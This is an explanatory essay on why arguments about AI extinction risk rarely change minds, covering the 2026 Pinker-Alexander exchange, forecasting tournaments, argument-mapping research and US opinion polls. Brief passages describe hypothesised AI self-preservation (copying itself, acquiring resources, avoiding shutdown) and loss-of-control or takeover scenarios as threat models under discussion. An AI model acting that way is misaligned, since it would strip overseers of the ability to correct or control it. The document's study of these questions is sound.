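Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline after he saw AI solve hard problems in mathematics. People who try to persuade one another about AI risk have usually had less success, and a common complaint is that arguing only hardens them. "Hardening" can mean several things. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 per cent. After a month of argument, they may give the same numbers, move apart to 30 and 0.01 per cent, or keep their numbers but come to despise each other. The evidence on AI mostly shows people keeping their numbers, with little sign that argument pushes their estimates apart, though hostility is easy to find in public quarrels.

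Hostility could still make people harder to persuade later. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the earlier version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, described a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future harms. Koçak and colleagues fear that disagreements that are now mainly about forecasts and causes will turn into conflicts of identity and value. Changing a forecast would then also mean letting down friends.

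### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that AI will kill everyone, but Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks it might. They had disagreed for years before they quarrelled. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) describes email exchanges in which Pinker, Gary Marcus and others were more impressed by the blunders of the language model GPT-3, while Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson were more impressed by its abilities.

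Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted a harsher comment, in which Pinker wrote that the people worried about extinction start with a couple of assumptions and then build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". That concern is fair, but he also called this a "bad epistemic habit" of their community, which he said had "jumped the shark" when it moved on from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with conscious computers.

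#### The challenge and the letters

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Alexander told Pinker on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". In another post that day, he accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that men like Alexander feared AI only because they were male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker said the debate was to have an audience vote and money at stake.

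Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that staged debates reduce a complicated subject to two sides, reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience. He thought that if Alexander wanted to bet, they should bet on checkable predictions. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and said that he had never criticised him or publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him names. But he thought most of the doom scenarios were preposterous, starting with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. He asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person.

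That distinction is sensible, but Pinker had not always kept to it, since his 2023 comment was about a community's habits of mind as well as its ideas. Alexander had also complained about insults that Pinker passed on, so the fact that Pinker never called him a name doesn't fully answer his complaint. However, rejecting the paperclip scenario doesn't insult anyone, and decades of debate separate that scenario from what Alexander himself has written.

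Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing about AI had been "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on stage and watch him "squirm". The letter is partly a joke (it says Californian law prevented a duel), but the complaint was serious. Alexander promised to answer Pinker's four main arguments first and then attack his honour.

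After two months of argument, neither Alexander nor Pinker seems to have changed his mind on the main question. In October, Alexander wrote that AI researchers were probably more worried by then than in the 2024 survey he cited. Pinker (2026) answered on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which takes most of an hour to read. Four days later, on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, the host, Michael Shermer, introduced him as someone who thinks the arguments for extinction deserve much more scrutiny.

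#### What is intelligence?

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single scale that runs from animals through dull and clever people to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replies that his argument doesn't require such a strong claim. He argues only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point overtake people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason for it to do so just below human ability. He also cites research on rats, primates and birds that found a general factor of ability, similar to the one behind human IQ tests. He says AI models show the same pattern, since the models that are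 best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

Both men are partly right, as some invented scores out of ten show.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Editing video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI model | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| New AI model | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Skilled person | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The new model beats the old one in every column, so it comes out ahead whatever weight each skill gets. Alexander can therefore say that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 without believing in a single scale of intelligence. The comparison between the new model and the person does depend on the weights. If all three skills count equally, the person wins by 22 points to 19, but if mathematics counts three times as much as each of the others, the model wins by 39 to 34. Until AI is better than people at everything, whether it is "smarter than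 humans" depends on what people want it to do.

This is less comforting than Pinker suggests. The skills that matter most for danger are ones such as hacking, persuasion and biology, and a system could be very dangerous while still being terrible at editing video. His point about observation and experiment is a good reason to doubt that an AI could learn everything overnight. But people have to observe and experiment too, and some learn far more than others from the same results.

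Alexander's evidence from successive AI models, whose skills improved together, is also weaker than it looks. Companies have made each generation of models larger and trained it on more of everything, so even unrelated skills would have improved together, just as children's feet grow and their reading improves as they get older. Alexander's remark that models improved at skills nobody had trained them for is better evidence, because it suggests that the skills have something in common.

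#### Where they misdescribe each other

Pinker attributes a belief in "perfect omniscience" to people worried about AI, but Alexander's argument doesn't depend on that belief. An AI that was merely much better than people at planning and science could still be dangerous.

Alexander makes a similar mistake. He tells Pinker that at each stage "you seem to have believed it was implausible" that AI would get any more intelligent. As evidence he quotes Pinker saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The full sentence, in Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), is "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve". In the same interview, Pinker said that human feedback would reduce the number of silly errors, and that artificial minds could do better than people at retrieving and digesting large amounts of information.

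The complaint behind the bad quotation still has some merit. Pinker had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. ChatGPT replied that this hadn't been specified, and Pinker explained that the model had never come across a text that spelled it out. Leading models soon stopped failing such questions, so a shortage of explicit text was not the obstacle he thought it was. His doubt about exponential improvement has held up poorly too, since the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially. But he also told the Gazette that there would "probably always" be devices that beat people at some challenges and not at others, which is still true of AI in late 2026.

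The economist Tyler Cowen had earlier accused Alexander of misrepresenting his argument about AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen said he was a big fan of Alexander's but called the account "a gross misrepresentation". He said it left out, among other things, his points about China and about uncertainty that can't be quantified.

Pinker begins his November reply by mixing up two dates. He quotes the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He then writes that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but that *AI 2027* gave 2027, "about six weeks from now", as the most likely year. That was its most likely year for the arrival of AGI. The killing comes three years later, and in only one of the scenario's two endings.

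#### What does a one-in-five chance of doom mean?

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five in one essay and one in three in another. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points".

The phrase is unfair to Alexander, whose fractions are not very precise, but it raises a real problem. When a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, anyone can collect all the days with that forecast and check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of them. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, so the best substitute is to look at a forecaster's record on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

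Alexander (2026) is unsure how far AI's success at forecasting extends. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published four days before Pinker's reply, he says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But he says researchers still need to learn how this success "decays" on less traditional questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a given party won. Questions about extinction are even less like election forecasts.

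Someone who refuses to give a number still has to decide what to do. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe acts as if the chance were close to zero, and one that shuts down the industry acts as if it were high. Rough estimates help people see which of these they believe. One in five and one in three would both justify drastic measures, so the difference between them hardly matters here, but the difference between one in five and one in a thousand matters a great deal. Pinker uses such numbers himself when he points out that Alexander's estimate is higher than a betting market's odds on Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

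#### What they agree on

Robbins observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. She thinks they disagree only about what kind of thing the machine is, and complains that readers notice one man's fear and the other's calm but hardly learn what the argument is about. Her Rand scores the match two and a half points to one in Pinker's favor.

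The observation is mostly right, but it makes Pinker and Alexander sound closer than they are. Robbins writes that Pinker proposes several safeguards, including legal liability for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. She also says Alexander sees only two possible futures, in which either alignment research succeeds or humanity permanently bans minds smarter than its own. He therefore opposes a ban only while he has some hope that the research will work. Pinker doesn't expect such minds in the form Alexander describes, so he has much less reason to want a ban as a fallback.

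Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how people would lose control. Pinker is reassured that AI needs chips and electricity that people make. Alexander expects people to hand over control of such things voluntarily. If Alexander is right, Pinker's safeguard would disappear just when people trusted AI most, as happens in *AI 2027*. This seems more useful to argue about than whether intelligence is one thing or many, because people can at least observe how much control companies and governments give to AI.

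The harshest language is about whether AI can suffer. According to Robbins, Pinker called concern for machine suffering "depraved", while Alexander compared people who dismiss that concern to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Each man accuses the other side of a moral failing, and evidence about AI's abilities can't settle that dispute.

#### People who did move

Some less committed people say that argument changed their minds. The writer Richard Hanania exchanged emails with Pinker about whether greater intelligence brings ever greater power, and interviewed the economist Robin Hanson, another sceptic. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania says these conversations shifted his views "quite a bit". He already knew both men, and nobody was judging who won.

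The writer of the blog Deep Dish announced that he was no longer an "AI doomer" and received hundreds of responses from Reddit, X, newsletters and elsewhere. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, he reports that he changed his mind about one part of his argument and defended another more strongly. Good arguments probably often have this mixed result, but a survey question about only whether he still feared extinction would not have shown it. These are anecdotes, and people who enjoy announcing a change of mind are not typical.

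### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, had already tried something close to Pinker's suggestion that people should bet on predictions they can check. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them on AI. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, explained their reasoning, and had incentives to persuade one another.

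By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The groups had exchanged a huge number of comments but still disagreed. The organisers found this puzzling, because people who respect each other's judgement should bring their estimates closer together when they learn that they disagree.

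Participants may not have respected each other's judgement on AI risk. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, who says he was selected for what seems to have been this tournament, compared the experts to stock pickers, who know far more about shares than most people but don't beat chance. He admitted the comparison is imperfect, since a stock picker with real skill would attract imitators who moved prices and wiped out the advantage. An AI expert could argue in turn that a good record of forecasting elections and wars is little evidence of skill at forecasting a technology that has never existed before.

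Both groups did badly on one early test of their forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent, but AI reached it in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, though predicting what AI can do is different from predicting whether it will kill everyone.

#### The adversarial collaboration

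The institute then asked a smaller group to find out why its members disagreed. In a 2023 project, reported in March 2024, eleven people who were worried about AI worked with eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read the same material, talked to each other and looked for the questions on which they differed most.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
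| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Each group moved slightly towards the other, but nearly all of the gap between them remained. Koçak and colleagues describe the project as months of structured work that produced little convergence.

The sceptics and the worried group made fairly similar forecasts for 2030. They disagreed mainly about what would happen later, and about how much evidence someone needs before believing in an outcome with no precedent. The sceptics generally expected change to come slowly and thought the worried group had to prove its case. The two groups' forecasts of severe harm over the next thousand years were surprisingly close, though "severe harm" included large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. Many of the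 sceptics apparently thought AI could do terrible damage, but not in this century.

The sceptics' estimate also implied a more serious risk than it might seem to. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.12 per cent chance would amount to nearly ten million expected deaths among eight billion people. A government that accepted this estimate could still have ample reason to regulate AI.

#### Why a good test may not bring people together

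The collaborators searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer to one such question would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point on average.

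Reasonable people can behave this way, even though it sounds like stubbornness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried person gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and thinks the testers are as likely as not to find the dangerous ability. She would raise her estimate to 28 per cent if they found it and lower it to 12 per cent if they didn't. A sceptic gives a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance that the testers will find the ability. He would raise his estimate to 0.55 per cent or lower it to 0.05 per cent. Both sets of numbers are consistent, because each person's current estimate equals the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each result is.

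If the testers find nothing, the gap between the two people's estimates shrinks from about 20 points to about 12. If the testers find the dangerous ability, both people become more worried, and the gap grows to about 27 points. But the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold, and the ratio of the worried person's estimate to his falls from 200 to about 50. So whether people have moved apart can depend on whether one measures the difference between their estimates or the ratio.

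### Mapping arguments without bringing people together

Koçak and colleagues wanted to find the causes of disagreement without months of meetings. In their study of the Lex Fridman podcast, which first appeared in December 2025, two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated. A third model compared the results with the source and merged them. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, or a value.

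This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the conflicting premises and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear once people settled something else.

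Facts made up 39 per cent of the premises in these arguments but 19 per cent of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11 per cent of the premises and 26 per cent of the root disagreements. The guests mostly agreed on the facts about the present and disagreed about what those facts would lead to. This fits what the forecasters found about one another.

The arguments about extinction mainly divided people who see AI as something its makers design from people who think it can develop in ways its makers don't foresee. Optimists argued, for instance, that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals, so it has no motive to harm anyone. Pessimists argued that AI could come to pursue goals with no place for people. On his podcast, Shermer asks Pinker nearly the same question, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

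The method has limits. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, but they were checking how arguments were extracted, not the later comparison between speakers. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, each used about a hundred times, so they provide much less evidence than 9,182 independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics. Fridman also chose the guests, so the counts of 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions don't measure how many experts hold each view.

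More importantly for persuasion, many of the pairs had never spoken to each other. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that in a real conversation people can clarify and concede points, which would remove some disagreements and create others. They offer the map mainly to bystanders and doubt it would help the people arguing.

#### Finding common ground by writing it down

In November 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology, published an article in *Asterisk* magazine with Daniel Kokotajlo and other contributors to *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people shouldn't let AI control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly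 using AI to speed up its own research.

This is a lot of agreement, including on policy, for two groups that readers treat as opposites. It was easier to reach because the two sides had set out to list what they shared, and because many of the statements were about what would follow if AGI arrived, which people can accept without agreeing on how likely AGI is. The two sides still disagreed about how soon strong AGI would come, so the article is better evidence that they had exaggerated their differences than that either persuaded the other.

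### Experiments on ordinary readers

Pinker, Alexander and the forecasters had thought about these questions for years. Most people haven't, so a headline might influence them more easily.

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments, published in 2025, on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did throughout.

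This is good evidence against the idea that an individual can worry about only one thing at a time. The experiments didn't test whether parliaments, newspapers or charities, which have limited time and money, neglect present harms when extinction is in the news. They also measured opinions soon after people read the headlines, so they can't show how long the extra worry lasted.

#### Which warnings people prefer

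In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction is a poor way to get the public involved. They work for the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. They say they were among those moved to act by "early warnings of mortal danger" and now want to mobilise others.

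They give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings might fail: people avoid thinking about their own death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and respond less to dangers unlike any they have experienced. The argument about death relies on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of mortality make people cling to their existing views. That support is weak because a 21-laboratory study later failed to reproduce one of the theory's standard results.

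In an October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans each saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between messages. The differences between themes are less certain because three messages may not represent a theme well. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message in which someone said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. A better-written warning about extinction might also have scored higher.

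The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or took action. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but choosing the most compelling of several messages is very different from doing either. Someone could find a message about jobs more compelling because they already agreed with it, even if a message about extinction told them something new. The result also depends on the question asked. In the study by Moreira and colleagues, the public ranked preventing AI from destroying humanity sixth among 40 priorities.

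Less than a year later, Coxon's thread about extinction reached more people than any of the earlier warnings. This counts against the paper's claim that such messages "struggle to capture attention", but not against its claim that they seldom lead to action. The advice in the paper rests on the hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for measures against AI's wider dangers. Following it is also risky, because people who join a campaign to protect their children might reasonably feel misled if they later find that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

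#### Hearing from the other side

The best-known evidence that arguments backfire comes from American party politics. In an experiment published in 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues recruited 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly. They paid some of them to follow, for a month, an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became noticeably more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

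The Republicans' reaction is evidence that people can move further apart, but it appeared in only one of the two groups, and later experiments have mostly failed to find the same thing. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people information for and against gun control, a higher minimum wage and the death penalty. People's views tended to move slightly toward the information, even when it contradicted what they already thought. Ro'ee Levy encouraged Facebook users to follow news outlets from the other side and found that they became less hostile to the other party, while their political opinions stayed about the same.

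Changing who people hear from may have very little effect in either direction. For three months during the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from like-minded sources. They found no measurable change in how extreme the users' views were or how the users felt about the other party. In the feed experiments on X, hostile posts made people angrier while they were reading, but the anger didn't last.

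The accounts in Bail's experiment mostly reposted well-known partisans, and a Republican who received 24 such messages a day may have reacted to the people as much as to their arguments. Levy's participants read news articles and could choose which outlets to follow. If the same difference applies to AI, a doubter who reads a few long articles by worried researchers will probably be more open to their case than one whose feed is full of posts calling doubters fools.

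## What does the wider public think about AI risk?

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI for Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The size of the gap depends partly on the answers people could choose from. In a recent Pew survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose a middle option. A poll without a middle option pushes people like these to choose a side.

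Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of 5,119 adults said so in February 2026, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow. From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said too fast and 8 per cent said too slow.

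Jacob Coxon's thread went viral between those two polls, but they show no jump in the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did, while AP-NORC apparently had very few such answers. The polls therefore aren't perfectly comparable, but this difference should, if anything, have raised AP-NORC's figure.

Pew and AP-NORC recruit respondents at random. YouGov, which has asked the most questions about extinction, surveys volunteers and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. Weighting can make up for a shortage of older people, but it can't do much if people who sign up for online surveys feel differently about technology from others their age.

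### Why answers about extinction seem to conflict

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. But in a 2023 survey of American adults, only about 4 per cent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 per cent for nuclear war. People who disagree about whether the public is alarmed can therefore each cite a survey in support.

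| What pollsters asked Americans | When | Answers about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely various threats are to wipe out humanity | 2023 | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| The single most likely cause of extinction | 2023 | 4% |
| Up to three most likely causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% |
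| Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Much of the conflict between polls comes from the difference between rating risks and ranking them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives nuclear war a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity this century, a pandemic 6 per cent and AI 5 per cent. She can say that AI worries her and still name nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction. If everyone thought as she does, everyone would say they were concerned about AI in one poll, but nobody would rank it first in another.

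Wording explains some of the rest. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac's question was about whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be concerned about a potential threat. The jump from 46 to 73 per cent therefore doesn't show that concern rose by 27 points in three years, though some of the increase may be real.

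#### Aliens and agreement

Agreement bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a question suggests, may inflate poll results about extinction. When YouGov asked in 2023 how likely various threats were to wipe out humanity, 44 per cent of respondents said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 62 per cent said the same of an act of God and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, only 2 per cent picked aliens.

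Probably very few Americans expect aliens to wipe them out. Many of those who called it somewhat likely may have been guessing, being agreeable, or using "somewhat likely" to mean "I can't rule it out". Some of the people who said the same about AI presumably did so for the same reasons, so the share who really expect AI to destroy humanity is probably lower than 44 per cent. Subtracting the 25 per cent for aliens would be wrong, though, because some people do believe in hostile aliens. Far more people picked AI than aliens in the later poll, so politeness alone doesn't explain the concern about AI.

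When a survey asks for a percentage, the "typical" answer can also depend on how the results are summarised. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation that studied British attitudes to extinction, describes its earlier work on Americans' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was about 15 per cent. A campaigner and a sceptic could each use the same data to describe the typical American's view, with the campaigner choosing the higher figure and the sceptic the lower. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that some people say "50 per cent" when they mean that they have no idea, and such answers would pull the median up.

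Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. In the 2023 survey that produced the 4 per cent figure, 9 per cent of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent thought so within 50.

#### How much people think about it

All these questions mention AI before people answer. Rethink Priorities notes that a campaign group, the Existential Risk Observatory, instead asked Americans and Dutch people to name the top three causes of extinction in their own words. This better tests what is already on people's minds, but it is also more likely to pick up whatever was in that week's news.

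People can say they are concerned about AI when a pollster asks but hardly think about it otherwise. In the 2023 survey, 72 per cent said they worried about AI little or not at all. AI was still a low priority for voters in September 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. An organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician who wants AI regulation, commissioned the poll. He would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. Blue Rose Research's polling had also put AI well down voters' lists of issues, even after it had quickly become more important to them.

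People can suddenly start to care about an issue that had been a low priority for them. In a discussion of its own polling published by The Argument, an American magazine, one speaker worried that it would take a crisis for this to happen with AI. Another pointed out that polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the right was ended.

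### Slowing AI and stopping it

Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Most still worried AI models would act on their own to harm people.

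*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result from a November survey by Blue Rose Research. Of slightly more than 2,000 adults, 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

The two results are fairly consistent if the button was the only alternative to letting AI continue. Everyone in Quinnipiac's 30 per cent would presumably push it. If six in ten of the 47 per cent who wanted to slow down also pushed it, because they preferred stopping to carrying on at full speed, the total would be 58 per cent without anyone having changed their mind between September and November.

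Pushing the button would also stop AI from advancing without removing the AI people already use. Pew found in February that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots. Someone who likes their current chatbot but fears more advanced ones could push the button and keep using the one they have.

Support for regulation is broad, but some poll questions are too vague to measure it well. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails", but few people oppose guardrails when they aren't told what these would involve or what the drawbacks would be. Its other question was better because it included a drawback: 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Quinnipiac didn't mention higher prices or the possibility of China getting ahead, and either might have reduced support.

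### What people worry about first

Jobs come up in nearly every poll. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI would increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs, and 65 per cent said it would decrease.

Far fewer people worry about their own job. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 62 per cent thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22 per cent of employed people were very or fairly worried about its effect on their current job. One exception is Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. He told the Associated Press that he imagines "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the motorway he knows (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

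People are gloomier about society than about themselves on other subjects too. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which voters said by 56 to 21 per cent that AI hurts job creation, but only by 30 to 26 per cent that it hurts their own lives. Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more Americans expected AI to erode people's abilities to think creatively and to form meaningful relationships than to improve them. Yet in the 2026 Pew survey, 21 per cent said chatbots helped their own creativity and 11 per cent said chatbots hurt it. Some people may be overrating how well they cope with AI, but they may also be right that it will hurt others more, especially those still learning.

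Concern about children appears mostly in responses to questions about education and about technology in general. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 per cent in April 2025 to 64 per cent in March 2026. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adults in February and March 2026, 79 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, but only 41 per cent were concerned that any technology would end the human race. Even more were concerned about misinformation and privacy than about children's development. Household bills come up mainly in opposition to data centres.

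More people worry about humans using AI to cause serious harm than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Losing control of a superintelligence is therefore the main worry of a large minority.

### Do people have a timeline?

Most polls ask whether AI is moving too fast, not when AGI will arrive, and people can answer the first question without having a view on the second. A teacher whose pupils have stopped writing their own essays may think AI is moving too fast even if she expects it never to match a good scientist.

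When YouGov asked in early 2026 whether any technology would become more intelligent than people, 19 per cent said one already had, 46 per cent thought it likely to happen eventually, and 23 per cent thought it not very likely or not at all likely. "Eventually" could mean 2028 or 2200. "Already" is also hard to interpret, because respondents might have been thinking of a chatbot that knows more facts than anyone alive, or of a chess computer.

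Other answers suggest that many people don't think AI is close to human ability. YouGov (2026) found in late May and early June that 43 per cent thought AI currently reasoned worse than people and 21 per cent thought it reasoned about as well. Gallup asked about several tasks in both 2023 and 2026, such as driving a car and giving medical advice, and in 2026 Americans on balance still rated AI as worse than people at all of them.

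Many Americans think AI reasons badly, is developing too fast and needs strict rules. They would have trouble finding a group online that shares all these views, because people there tend to assume that anyone who wants strict rules expects AGI soon.

### How opinion has changed

Pollsters have rarely asked the same question about AI for many years, as Our World in Data points out. Where they have, opinion has changed less than headlines about a sudden backlash suggest. In August 2023, 52 per cent of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, the same share as in the recent survey Roser cites. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, fell to 31 per cent in 2025 and rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The rise since 2025 reversed most of the earlier fall, so a comparison that starts in 2025 exaggerates how far the public has turned against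 AI.

Young adults' views have changed more. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes a similar rise in Pew's surveys and links it to worry about jobs. Young people also use AI more than older people do, so inexperience probably isn't the reason.

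Strong feelings may be growing faster than general disapproval. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 30 per cent of the 5,154 adults surveyed in the summer of 2026 said they were angry about AI, up from 19 per cent in late 2024.

#### A split between the parties

In 2020 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* that AI risk could become politicised. For several years American voters showed little sign of this. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry that AI would end humanity. As late as October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, found that people's politics had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI.

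By September 2026 there was a clear gap between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly moved among conservatives. Pew and the Rutgers researchers found reversals on related questions.

| Question | Period | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
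| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 to 2026 | 42% to 61% | 45% to 44% |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers) | 2024 to 2026 | 56% to 44% | 45% to 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | 2024 to 2026 | 54% to 74% | 70% to 61% |

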